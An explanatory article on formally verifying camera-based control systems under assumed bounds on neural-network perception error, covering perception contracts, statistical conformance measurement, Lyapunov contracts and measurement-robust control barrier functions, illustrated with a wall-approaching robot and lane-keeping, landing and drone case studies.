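# Proving a Controller Safe Under an Assumed Bound on Perception Error

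## The control loop and the error in what it sees

Many robots, cars and drones navigate by camera. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a control program uses those numbers to set steering, throttle and braking. Control engineers can often prove that the control program keeps the machine safe when the numbers are right, but they have no comparable proof that the network gets the numbers right. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted in an article in Nautilus that the control module bases its decisions on perception results that aren't guaranteed to be correct. Testing helps, but it covers only the cases that someone thinks to test.

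Researchers in control theory and formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification) have worked out a partial answer. They assume that the network's outputs differ from the true values by at most a stated amount, and they prove that the machine stays safe for every error within that bound. The result is a theorem, but it guarantees a real machine's safety only if the assumption holds for that machine.

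### The loop

The true state, written s, collects the actual values of the physical quantities in which engineers state the safety requirement, such as position and speed. The controller has no direct access to it. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of the loop as four steps, which in slightly different letters are:

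- Sensor: o = g(s, w). The camera produces an image o, which depends on the state and on surrounding conditions w, such as light and weather.
- Perception: ŝ = h(o). The network computes a state estimate ŝ, its value for the state or for part of it.
- Controller: u = π(ŝ). The control program picks an action u.
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u). The machine moves, and the state becomes s′.

Substituting each line into the next gives s′ = f(s, π(h(g(s, w)))). The physics f depends on the true state s, but the controller π acts on the estimate h(g(s, w)), and any error in that estimate enters through g and h.

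*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) analyses a lane-keeping car that fits this pattern. The car's state is its position and heading. A network called LaneNet picks out the lane markings in an image of 512 by 256 pixels, and further steps turn them into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A short formula converts these two numbers into a steering angle. A simpler example with the same structure is a robot that drives straight towards a wall and must stay at least 2 m away from it. Its state is the distance d to the wall, its action is the closing speed v, and its camera and network supply an estimate d̂ of the distance.

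### Why the requirement is about states and not about images

The requirement to stay in the lane is easy to write down as |c| < L/2, where c is the car's offset from the lane centre and L is the width of the lane. The wall robot's requirement is d ≥ 2. Both are formulas over the state, so a proof can use them.

Nobody has a mathematical formula for the statement "this image shows a lane 0.4 m to the left." A three-colour image of 512 by 256 pixels is a list of 393,216 numbers, and the formula would have to accept exactly those lists that show such a lane, whether with worn paint, on wet asphalt, in low sun, or with a truck covering half of the marking. Engineers train a network because they have no such formula. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) concludes that without a formal specification of which images belong to which true state, nobody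 can formally prove that the network meets its requirements.

Many tools for verifying neural networks prove that small changes to a given image change the output only a little. If the network misjudged the original image, this property guarantees a similar error on nearby images. The camera is also hard to verify. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know all the conditions that affect an image, or how each one affects it, and conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor function. Some groups do model a camera and a particular scene geometrically, but this ties their results to that model. The perception gap is the lack of a formal link between raw sensor data and the state that engineers use to define safety.

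The usual way around this problem is to leave the image out of the specification. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can realistically specify lane markings by pixel colour, but anyone can say what the network's output should equal. The perception error is then the difference between the network's estimate and the true value, e = ŝ − s.

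An error bound is a set or radius within which the perception error is assumed or shown to lie. The simplest bound is a single number ε with |e| ≤ ε. The Nautilus article compares it to a bad speedometer. A driver who knows the needle is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) use a more refined bound in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They let the set of possible errors depend on the measurement, so one image can have a narrower bound than another.

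### The wall, with and without an error

Suppose the wall robot obeys the rule v ≤ 0.5(d − 2), where d is distance in metres and v is speed in metres per second. At 10 m it may travel at up to 4 m/s, and at 2 m it must stand still.

This rule is safe when the robot knows the exact distance. Suppose the robot resets its speed every 0.1 s and always drives as fast as the rule allows. Starting at 10 m, it covers 0.4 m in the first step, which leaves it at 9.6 m with a new limit of 3.8 m/s. (The example assumes the brakes can manage the 2 m/s² needed to slow by 0.2 m/s in 0.1 s.) The remaining gap, d − 2, shrinks by 5 per cent at each step, so it never becomes negative if the robot starts at 2 m or more, and the robot never gets closer than 2 m.

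The argument shows that the states with d ≥ 2 form an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. Here the invariant set equals the set of safe states, but usually it has to be smaller. A car at the edge of its lane, moving outwards at speed, is still in the lane, but no steering command will keep it there, so that state cannot belong to any invariant set of safe states. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore require of such a set R that every state in it is safe and that from every state in it some action leads to a state in R.

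If the network overestimates the distance by 1 m, the estimate is 3 m when the robot is 2 m from the wall, and the rule still allows 0.5 m/s. The robot slows down as the estimate approaches 2 m, which happens at a true distance of 1 m. If the overestimate is 3 m, the estimate is still 3 m when the robot hits the wall, so it can hit the wall at up to 0.5 m/s. The control program contains no mistake in either case.

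Underestimates do not cause this harm. A robot whose network reports 1 m too little stops near 3 m, which is safe but further away than necessary. The effect of an overestimate also depends on the robot's distance. At 10 m, an overestimate of 1 m only raises the permitted speed from 4 to 4.5 m/s, but at exactly 2 m any overestimate takes the robot out of the invariant set.

### The form of the proof

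The results in this field share one logical form. Take an invariant set R that contains only safe states, and suppose that:

- the system starts in R;
- for every state in R, and under all conditions in which the system will operate, the perception error lies within the bound;
- for every state in R, and for every estimate that the bound allows there, the controller's action leads to a state in R.

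Then the system stays in R, and is therefore safe, for as long as it runs. The proof is by induction. The system is in R now, so the error is within the bound, so the next state is also in R, and the same reasoning applies to that state. The bound need only hold in R, but this does not make the proof circular, because each step uses the bound only at a state that the previous step has already placed in R.

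It matters that the error bound covers every state in R, because feedback can lead the system to a state where the estimate is bad. A low average error is therefore not enough by itself to prove the controller safe. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives an example with a one-dimensional system that is unstable, meaning that without control its deviations grow. Perception is perfect throughout an interval except around a single point. Although the system starts inside the interval and its controller aims for targets there, the error around that point is enough to drive the system out of the interval and make it unstable.

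This way of dividing a proof is an instance of assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method for verifying large systems piece by piece. Engineers write down what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and two components fit together if the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the other. For a vision-based machine, Peper and colleagues describe the system as typically split between the observer, which covers image formation and the estimate computed from the image, and the controller. The perception claim is that the error stays within the bound, and the control claim is that the rest of the system is safe whenever it does. Mitra and colleagues call these claims conformance and correctness in their survey.

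The division helps because the control claim does not involve images. It concerns a known program, a model of the physics and a set of possible errors, which researchers can handle using decades of work on verifying control systems. If engineers retrain the network, the control claim still holds as long as the bound does, and they need to renew only the evidence for the perception claim. Hsieh and colleagues say that the problem has shifted from verifying the network to showing that the bound describes it, and that they will offer statistical evidence for this rather than a proof. The section "Can the assumed bound be checked?" covers whether stronger evidence is possible.

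Besides the bound on perception error, Astorga and colleagues' theorem requires that the model of the environment reproduce every behaviour of the real one. If the wall robot's brakes are weaker than in the model, even a perfect network will not keep the robot safe.

### Reading the bound in two directions

A bound on perception error limits the estimate for a given true state, and it also limits the true state for a given estimate. Suppose the network's distance estimate is always within 10 per cent of the true distance. If the true distance is 10 m, the estimate lies between 9 and 11 m. If the estimate is 10 m, the true distance lies between 10/1.1 and 10/0.9, or about 9.1 and 11.1 m. The two intervals differ because the maximum error depends on the true distance, which is unknown in the second case.

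Offline proofs go from the true state to the estimates. For each true state in the invariant set, the verifier checks every estimate that the bound allows. It can do this because the proof treats the true state as a variable that ranges over all its possible values. For the wall robot, the check fails at d = 2, where the estimate can be 2.2 m and the rule then permits 0.1 m/s towards the wall. A perception contract is a bound in this direction because it lists, for each true state, the estimates that perception may return without endangering the invariant.

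A running machine has only the estimate, so it must use the contract in the opposite direction, from estimate to true state. Miao and colleagues call the set of true states for which the contract allows a given estimate the preimage of the contract. If the real network's outputs always respect the contract, this set always contains the true state. The wall robot can then act on the nearest distance in the set. With an estimate of 10 m, it assumes 9.1 m and drives at about 3.5 m/s instead of 4 m/s. Under the 10 per cent bound, this corrected rule never takes it closer than 2 m to the wall. Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set, also start from the states compatible with a measurement.

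### Bounded sensor noise before learned perception

This logic doesn't depend on neural networks. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved collision avoidance for wheeled robots with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their rules compare the distance to an obstacle with the distance the robot needs to stop. For a robot that holds a speed v, brakes with deceleration b and reacts within T seconds, the required distance to a stationary obstacle is v²/(2b) + vT. At 4 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, that is 4.4 m. The wall robot at 10 m has 8 m before it reaches its limit, so its linear rule is more cautious at that range.

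Mitsch and colleagues then let the measured position differ from the true one by up to a fixed amount Δ. The controller decides using the measured position, but the robot moves from its true position, so they add Δ to the required distance. When the speed is uncertain, the controller assumes the measured value plus the largest possible error. The theorem covers moving obstacles with a known top speed, and guarantees that the robot never collides while the robot itself is moving. It holds for every value of Δ, because Δ stays a symbol throughout the proof. A specific value is needed only when someone builds a robot, and they say it can come from the sensor's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver, or from experimental measurement. They add that if the bound holds only with some probability, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety.

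Classical estimation and robust control had long given guarantees of this sort in aerospace and process control, where engineers could specify the system in detail. Images were hard to model in that detail. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) gave what its authors believed to be the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system. It applies to machines with known linear dynamics and a controller designed to keep the machine close to the states it visited in training.

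A learned network, unlike a GPS receiver, has no datasheet. Miao and colleagues start from the observation that engineers know fairly well where traditional sensors work and where they stop working, but do not know this for learned perception. YOLO, a widely used object detector, and LaneNet come without error specifications, and nobody has fully charted how their accuracy varies with light and weather. In one of the simulated driving scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the detector misses a nearby vehicle altogether, so there is no distance estimate to which a bound in metres could apply.

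## Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies the set M(s) of estimates permitted at each true state s. Engineers derive it by working backwards from the safety requirement. It may allow large errors in some states and require nearly perfect estimates in others.

### Two conditions and a short proof

In the control loop, the estimate is h(g(s, w)) and the next state is f(s, π(ŝ)), where w stands for the surrounding conditions. As before, R is an invariant set that contains only safe states, and W is the set of conditions in the operating domain. Miao and colleagues define a perception contract for the network as a map M that meets two conditions:

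- Conformance: for every s in R and every w in W, the estimate h(g(s, w)) lies in M(s).
- Correctness: for every s in R and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) lies in R.

Together the two conditions give safety by induction. In any state s in R, conformance guarantees that the network's estimate is in M(s), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is in R, so a system that starts in R never leaves it. The proof holds even if the light and weather change between steps, because conformance covers every w in W.

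Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If M(s) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but correctness fails if one of those estimates leads to a dangerous action. If M(s) is empty, correctness holds because there are no estimates to check, but no network conforms. In a useful contract, M(s) is large enough to contain the estimates the network returns and small enough that the controller acts safely on every estimate in it.

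Astorga and colleagues define a contract slightly differently, as any formula that guarantees correctness, whether or not a given network satisfies it. The safety theorem is essentially the same. Under both definitions, engineers can prove correctness but can only test whether a network satisfies the contract (see "Can the assumed bound be checked?").

### The wall robot's contract

For the robot that approaches a wall, the contract fits in one line. The robot sets its speed to v = 0.5(d̂ − 2) and holds it for 0.1 s, so a robot at distance d is at d − 0.05(d̂ − 2) one step later. That distance is at least 2 m exactly when

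d̂ ≤ 2 + 20(d − 2).

The robot stays far enough away after the next step exactly when the estimate satisfies this inequality, so the inequality is the largest contract that this controller and this invariant allow. Subtracting d from both sides gives the largest permitted overestimate, 19(d − 2).

| True distance | Largest permitted estimate | Largest permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 0 |
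| 2.01 m | 2.20 m | 0.19 m |
| 2.05 m | 3.00 m | 0.95 m |
| 2.40 m | 10.00 m | 7.60 m |

The tolerable error is zero at the boundary and grows quickly with distance from it. The contract puts no lower limit on the estimate, so it bounds the error on only one side.

By contrast, a fixed error of up to 10 per cent can break the contract, but only in the last 1.1 cm before the 2 m limit, because an estimate of 1.1d satisfies the contract whenever d is at least about 2.011 m. This is enough to make the proof fail, and the robot can travel well past the limit. If its network always overestimates distance by 10 per cent, the robot keeps moving until its estimate is 2 m, at a true distance of about 1.82 m.

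No one can guarantee that a real network will never overestimate at one particular distance, so the usual remedy is to change the controller. If the rule becomes v = 0.5(d̂ − 2.3), the same calculation gives d̂ ≤ 2.3 + 20(d − 2), and the robot tolerates an overestimate of 0.3 m even at the boundary. With perfect perception, it now stops at 2.3 m.

The table also shows how much a contract depends on the model of the physics. At a true distance of 2.40 m, an estimate of 10 m is acceptable only if the robot can drive at 4 m/s for a tenth of a second and then halt at once. With real brakes, the state would have to include the speed, and the invariant set would contain only combinations of distance and speed from which the robot can stop in time. The permitted errors would be much smaller.

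In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Luca Carlone says "You don't need perfect perception", since perception only has to be good enough not to endanger safety. The contract defines exactly what "good enough" means in each state. For most machines, though, nobody can solve the inequality by hand, because the state has several dimensions and the controller contains trigonometric functions and limits.

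### Computing a contract cell by cell

Hsieh, Li and colleagues computed a contract for the lane-keeping car numerically in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). They call it an approximate abstraction of perception because they prove correctness but only measure how closely the real network conforms to it.

The car is a small electric vehicle, the Polaris GEM e2, simulated in Gazebo. It drives at 2.8 m/s in a straight lane 4 m wide. LaneNet's estimates of offset and angle feed a standard steering rule called the Stanley controller, which steers by at most 0.61 radians (about 35 degrees). The invariant requires that the tracking error, the length of the vector formed by the true offset and the true angle, never grow from one step to the next. If this holds, a car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane direction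 never crosses the lane line.

The method divides these starting states into rectangular cells. In an 8×10 grid, each cell covers 0.3 m of offset and 3 degrees of angle. For each cell, the method builds a disc of permitted estimates in two steps.

The first step is to find the centre of the disc. The researchers collect images whose true offset and angle they know, run LaneNet on them, and fit a linear function from the true values to the network's estimates. LaneNet has systematic biases that differ from cell to cell, so a disc centred on the true values could miss most of its estimates.

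The radius then comes from the safety requirement, not the data. The optimisation solver Gurobi searches all states in the cell and all possible estimates to find the estimate nearest the centre that leads to a violation of the invariant. The radius is set just below that distance, with a deduction for the solver's numerical error. If no estimate can cause a violation, the radius is infinite.

Suppose the wall robot's network overestimates distance by 5 per cent, so the centre is 1.05d, and consider the cell from 2.05 m to 2.15 m. At 2.05 m, the centre is about 2.15 m and the first harmful estimates lie just above 3 m, a gap of 0.85 m. At 2.15 m the gap is 2.74 m, but the whole cell shares one radius, so the radius is the smaller gap, 0.85 m. Splitting the cell at 2.10 m would allow the outer half a radius of about 1.8 m. In a cell that begins at 2.00 m, the centre itself is harmful at the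 near end, and the contract there is empty.

Because every disc stops short of the nearest harmful estimate, correctness holds by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also check the C code with CBMC, a tool that searches a program exhaustively for violations of a stated property. They replace the network with a function that may return any value in the disc, and CBMC confirms that the controller code and the vehicle model preserve the invariant for every such value. This catches differences between the mathematics and the program, such as the code's use of a different arctangent function from the one in the formula to avoid division by zero.

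### Measuring how often the network conforms

Hsieh and colleagues then measure how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside the discs. For each cell, they collect at least 300 fresh images, drawn uniformly from the states in the cell and from a set of simulated conditions (roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn). The cell's empirical precision, p̂, is the share of these images whose estimate falls inside the disc. The true precision, p, is the probability that the estimate for a new image from the same distribution falls inside.

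Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, connects the two. With N images, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For N = 300 and δ = 0.1, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) is about 0.062. If 291 of the 300 estimates fall inside, p̂ is 0.97, and the true precision is at least 0.908 with 90 per cent confidence. If all 300 fall inside, this lower bound rises only to 0.938.

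Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 11,500 images per cell. The 90 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately, so in a grid of 160 cells, up to 16 of the lower bounds could be expected to be wrong. Dividing δ by 160 gives 90 per cent confidence in all 160 bounds at once, but increases the margin with 300 images to 0.111.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading p as the probability that the car is safe. The value of p depends on the distribution of the test images, and a real car doesn't encounter states and weather uniformly at random. p also applies to single images. With a precision of 0.95 along its actual route, a car that makes ten estimates a second would violate its contract about once every two seconds. Most of these violations would do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover any of them.

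### Where the lane-keeping contract fails

The researchers computed contracts for grids of 8×5, 8×10 and 8×20 cells, taking about 4 to 23 minutes per grid. Precision rose with finer grids, and several cells in the finest grid exceeded 90 per cent. Finer grids help partly because a linear function fits the network better over a small range, and partly because a small cell doesn't need a radius large enough to cover a nearby state with much larger errors. Precision also rose when the test images came only from the two-lane road, since LaneNet's estimates vary less under fewer conditions.

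In all the grids, precision was low around the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the invariant fails whenever the tracking error grows. A perfectly centred and aligned car has a tracking error of zero, so any error in the estimate makes it steer away and increases the tracking error. If LaneNet's bias puts the centre of the disc among the harmful estimates, the contract is empty. Otherwise, the disc's radius is close to zero. The wall robot had the same problem at 2 m, but here the boundary of the invariant runs through the middle of the lane.

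Hsieh and colleagues say that the failure at the centre matters little, because a centred car is in no danger, and they test a weaker invariant that avoids this failure. The tracking error may grow as long as it stays at or below 1.27, which keeps the car well inside the lane. With this invariant, the bad cells at the centre disappear. The bad cells in two corners of the grid remain, and there the car is in danger because it is far from the centre and already pointing outwards. So a low score may reflect bad perception, a dangerous state or an invariant stricter than safety needs.

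They also ran the car with the contract in place of LaneNet. At each step, the simulator drew a random estimate from the coarsest contract's disc and passed it to the controller. Over 50 runs of 3 seconds, the average tracking error was close to the error with LaneNet. This is evidence that the contract describes average behaviour, but an average over short runs gives little information about the rare large errors that invalidate a safety proof.

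The same method gave nearly the same results for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. A ResNet-18 image model estimates the robot's offset and angle from the middle of the row. The robot hits the plants if its offset exceeds 0.38 m, and the network becomes very inaccurate when the angle exceeds 30 degrees. The researchers used grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells and images of five simulated fields, with maize at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Precision again rose with finer grids and was low near the equilibrium and in the corners where the robot was about to violate the invariant. This time the equilibrium cells formed a diagonal band, because the robot's error function combines offset and angle differently. The two systems have different vehicles, networks and scenery, so the pattern probably comes more from the method and the invariant than from LaneNet.

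### Contracts learned as logical formulas

A disc only crudely approximates the set of harmless estimates. Any underestimate is harmless for the wall robot, but a disc excludes large underestimates as well as large overestimates. Astorga and colleagues replaced the discs with logical formulas, which can describe irregular and one-sided sets.

The method starts from images with known true states and runs the network on each to get an estimate. Gurobi labels each pair of true state and estimate positive if acting on the estimate would preserve the invariant, and negative otherwise. A learner then builds a decision tree, a nested series of if-then tests, that separates the positive pairs from the negative ones without error. A verifier, also Gurobi, searches the whole region the tree accepts for a pair that would break the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the negative examples,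 and the learner starts again. If it finds none, the tree is a contract that includes every positive pair in the data and has been checked between the data points as well.

One of the resulting contracts applies to a car that is between 0.6 and 1.2 m to the left of the lane centre and pointing back towards it by 0.10 to 0.16 radians. Let e₁ be the error in the estimated offset and e₂ the error in the estimated angle, each positive when the estimate is too far to the right. If e₁ + e₂ is below 0.163, the contract requires only that e₂ be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Otherwise, the sum must be below 0.415 and a further inequality on offset and angle must hold.

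The formula limits positive errors because they make the controller steer left, away from the centre. It does not limit negative errors. Like the wall robot's contract, this one is one-sided, but nobody wrote it by hand. Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could, because a network's errors vary from region to region.

The lane-keeping study used 24,144 simulated images and 40 regions. The researchers relaxed the invariant near the centre of the lane, so that the tracking error had to shrink or stay the same only when it was above 1. They also let the speed take any value from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. The program found contracts in all 40 regions, after an average of 15 rounds in the easier regions and 30 in the harder ones. With the original invariant and a fixed speed, the same kind of formula succeeded in 31 of the 40.

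In 10 of the 40 regions, some training images led to violations. The contracts there are valid but exclude those images, so LaneNet doesn't conform to the contracts. Engineers can still use them as specifications to see where to improve the network or where not to let the car go.

Astorga and colleagues also compared their contracts with the discs on the same car at a fixed speed. In regions where all training images were harmless, the discs contained about 95 per cent of the estimates and the contracts nearly all of them. In the other regions, the discs contained only about half of the harmless estimates. Computing the discs took about 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for the contracts.

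The verifier uses Gurobi, which approximates trigonometric functions and works with rounded numbers, so it sometimes reports counterexamples that the contract excludes. A second program, Z3, filters these out. When only false counterexamples remain, the researchers accept the contract, though they acknowledge that they have not strictly proved it in those cases.

They propose using contracts to monitor a system during tests. In one simulated scene, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes and pointing towards the middle lane, but LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller doesn't correct the heading. At low speed the car stays within its invariant despite this mistake, but at higher speed it would leave. A monitor that only checks whether the car is still within its invariant would therefore pass the slow run. The contract flags the estimate because it requires estimates to be harmless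 at every speed the invariant allows.

Such a monitor needs the true state, so it works only where other sensors can measure that state. On the road, a vehicle has to use the contract in reverse, as Miao and colleagues do to correct estimates during driving ("What wide bounds cost"). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes learning inverse contracts from data and using them to land a quadcopter ("Conformal sets of possible states").

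### Shrinking the conditions until a contract works

In both lane-keeping studies, the researchers fix the conditions in advance, so if the network is too inaccurate at dawn, the contract fails for both dawn and day. An algorithm called DaRePC (2023), short for data and requirement guided perception contracts, instead starts with a wide range of light or weather and removes the parts that prevent a proof.

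It also builds the contract in the opposite order from Hsieh and colleagues. The data now determine both the centre and the radius of each set of estimates. The user chooses a conformance level, such as 90 per cent, and the algorithm makes the sets just wide enough to contain that share, plus a small allowance, of the sampled estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, an allowance of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent require about 34,500 samples. The construction therefore provides conformance at the chosen level, but correctness may fail.

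To check correctness, the algorithm computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach if perception returned anything in the contract. If that region lies inside the requirement, the algorithm is finished. Otherwise, it divides the starting states into smaller groups, narrows the conditions around a nominal case in which the system is known to work, and learns a new contract. It ends with either a contract and the conditions for which it holds, or a set of starting states and conditions that lead to a violation.

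Its developers tested it on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A neural network finds fixed points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. The environmental conditions were the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

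After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract with a measured conformance of 92.4 per cent. It had removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light. It had also removed conditions in which the ambient light was close to normal but the sun stood at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians to the runway. In those conditions, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with weaker ambient light, the sunlight compensated for the darkness and landing worked. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction.

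Simulations agreed with the map. All 30 test landings under the remaining conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 under the removed conditions violated it. One of the 30 successful landings still left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable. This can happen because the network conformed on most images but not all, and the computed region is certain to contain the aircraft only if the network conforms on every image.

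The gap is wider in a second study, of a small drone that flies through a series of gates. Its position estimates come from a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about the drone's position and discards those that don't fit the latest image. Because these estimates were so sensitive, the developers set the target at 70 per cent, and the contract contained 72.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights succeeded in the fog and light conditions that the algorithm kept, and 19 of 20 failed outside them. The method works well for finding bad conditions, but it gives only a weak proof about the drone, because the induction needs the estimate to lie in the contract at every step, and more than a quarter of the sampled estimates didn't.

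The particle filter's estimate depends on images from the last few moments as well as the current one, but M(s) depends only on the current state. The developers dealt with this by sampling along the drone's planned path, so their measured conformance applies to flights close to that path.

### Contracts that prove convergence

An invariant shows that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. A landing aircraft, for example, also has to close in on its planned path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is larger the further the system is from its goal. If this quantity always decreases outside a target region, the system must end up in that region.

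Suppose the wall robot should stop at 3 m and may reverse if it is too close, so that v = 0.5(d̂ − 3). Take V = (d − 3)² and let e = d̂ − d be the perception error. If the robot adjusts its speed continuously, V changes at the rate

−(d − 3)² − (d − 3)e.

This is negative whenever |d − 3| is greater than |e|. If the error never exceeds 0.5 m in either direction, the robot converges to the stretch between 2.5 and 3.5 m. The contract is now two-sided because stopping too far away also counts as a failure.

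The general definition keeps conformance but changes correctness to require that V decrease outside the target for every estimate in M(s). Li and colleagues' algorithm learns the contract from data in the same way as DaRePC. It then divides the state space into a fine grid and bounds the rate of change of V in each cell using CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a function over a whole cell. If the upper bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target, the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again.

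The algorithm was tested on a landing aircraft whose target is a position error of less than 3.6 m. One set of images came from a simulator with varying light and sun angle, and the other from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. For both, the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions under which convergence can be proved. Each set of conditions describes an operating domain based on what the controller can tolerate. These domains have irregular shapes, so a simple limit on each factor would either include conditions where the proof fails or exclude ones where it holds.

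These maps have two limitations. First, Li and colleagues define conformance as holding for every state and condition, but the learning step guarantees it only for a chosen share of samples, with a chosen confidence. The convergence theorem holds exactly for an aircraft whose estimates always stay within the contract, but the real network's estimates may not. Second, the maps cover only the variables that the researchers chose. The Google Earth map includes light and snow, but not a wet runway, a dirty lens or a parked vehicle on the markings.

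## Measurement-robust control barrier functions

A perception contract comes from an offline check of one controller, whereas a control barrier function is used to check actions while the system runs. At every moment, a small optimisation program compares the proposed action with a safety condition and, if the action fails, replaces it with the nearest one that passes. The measurement-robust version tightens the condition so that it holds for every true state compatible with the current estimate.

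### The barrier condition and the filter

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function B of the state that is zero or positive at the safe states and negative elsewhere. For the wall robot, B = d − 2. The controller does not have to keep B constant. It only has to limit how fast B falls. For a large class of machines, the rate of change of B has the form

dB/dt = a(s) + b(s)·u,

where u is the command, a(s) is the rate of change with no command, and b(s) is the effect of each unit of command. The CBF condition is

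a(s) + b(s)·u ≥ −α(B(s)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, α(B) is large and B may fall quickly. At the boundary α(B) is zero, so B may not fall at all. B counts as a CBF if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition.

The wall robot stands still without a command, so a = 0, and its distance to the wall decreases at rate v, so b = −1. With α(B) = 0.5B, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5(d − 2), or v ≤ 0.5(d − 2). This is the speed rule from the first section, so that rule is a CBF condition.

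If a controller meets the condition at every safe state, the safe set is invariant. This is because B can fall no faster than a quantity y that obeys dy/dt = −α(y), and such a quantity never drops below zero. For example, the wall robot's gap d − 2 keeps shrinking but never becomes negative. Dean and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work on CBFs, including *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* by Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016).

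The theorem also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple (the Lipschitz constant) of the change in its input. Without this property, the equations of motion might not have a unique solution.

Engineers usually apply the condition as a filter. Some other controller, such as a neural network or a person with a joystick, proposes a command u₀, and the filter solves

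minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to a(s) + b(s)·u ≥ −α(B(s)).

At 10 m, the wall robot's filter passes a proposed 3 m/s unchanged and cuts a proposed 5 m/s to 4 m/s. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which small computers can do hundreds of times a second. The safety proof covers any controller that proposes the commands, however bad, because only the filtered command reaches the motors. However, the filter requires the robot's true state as input.

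### Adding a margin for the perception error

Suppose the filter has only an estimate of the state, and the true state lies within a distance ε of it. Ideally, the filter would choose a command that meets the condition at every state within that distance. Dean and colleagues state this requirement, but it amounts to infinitely many inequalities, one for each possible state, and is hard to verify or build into a fast program. So they replace it with a single inequality at the estimate, plus a margin.

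To find the margin, collect the terms of the condition into c(s, u) = a(s) + b(s)·u + α(B(s)), so that a command is acceptable when c ≥ 0. Let L_a, L_b and L_α be the Lipschitz constants of a(s), b(s) and α(B(s)). They bound how fast each term can change from one state to another. Between the estimate ŝ and the true state s, a(s) changes by at most εL_a and α(B(s)) by at most εL_α. The vector b(s) changes by at most εL_b, but the command multiplies it, so the product changes by at most εL_b‖u‖. Together,

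|c(s, u) − c(ŝ, u)| ≤ ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖).

The measurement-robust condition subtracts this largest possible difference:

a(ŝ) + b(ŝ)·u + α(B(ŝ)) − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖) ≥ 0.

A function B for which some command always meets this condition is a measurement-robust control barrier function (MR-CBF). If a command meets the condition at the estimate ŝ, then c(s, u) at the true state s is at least c(ŝ, u) minus the margin, and so at least zero. The command therefore meets the ordinary CBF condition at the true state, and the safe set is invariant by the ordinary theorem. If ε is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

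For the wall robot, only L_α matters. The drift a is zero everywhere and b is −1 everywhere, so L_a and L_b are zero, and α(B) = 0.5(d − 2) changes by 0.5 per metre. The condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2 − ε).

With an estimate of 10 m and ε = 1 m, the robot may drive at 3.5 m/s instead of 4 m/s. It stops when the estimate reaches 3 m, so the true distance is between 2 m and 4 m. The margin is no larger than necessary here, since 3.5 m/s is exactly the safe speed at 9 m, the nearest possible distance.

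The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 m from the centre of a pillar and its command is a velocity in any direction. Then b(s) is the direction from the pillar to the robot, and an error in the robot's position can make that direction wrong too. With a position error of 0.5 m at a distance of 5 m, the direction can be wrong by about 0.1 radians, so at 2 m/s the robot could approach the pillar 0.2 m/s faster than calculated. This difference grows in proportion to the commanded speed.

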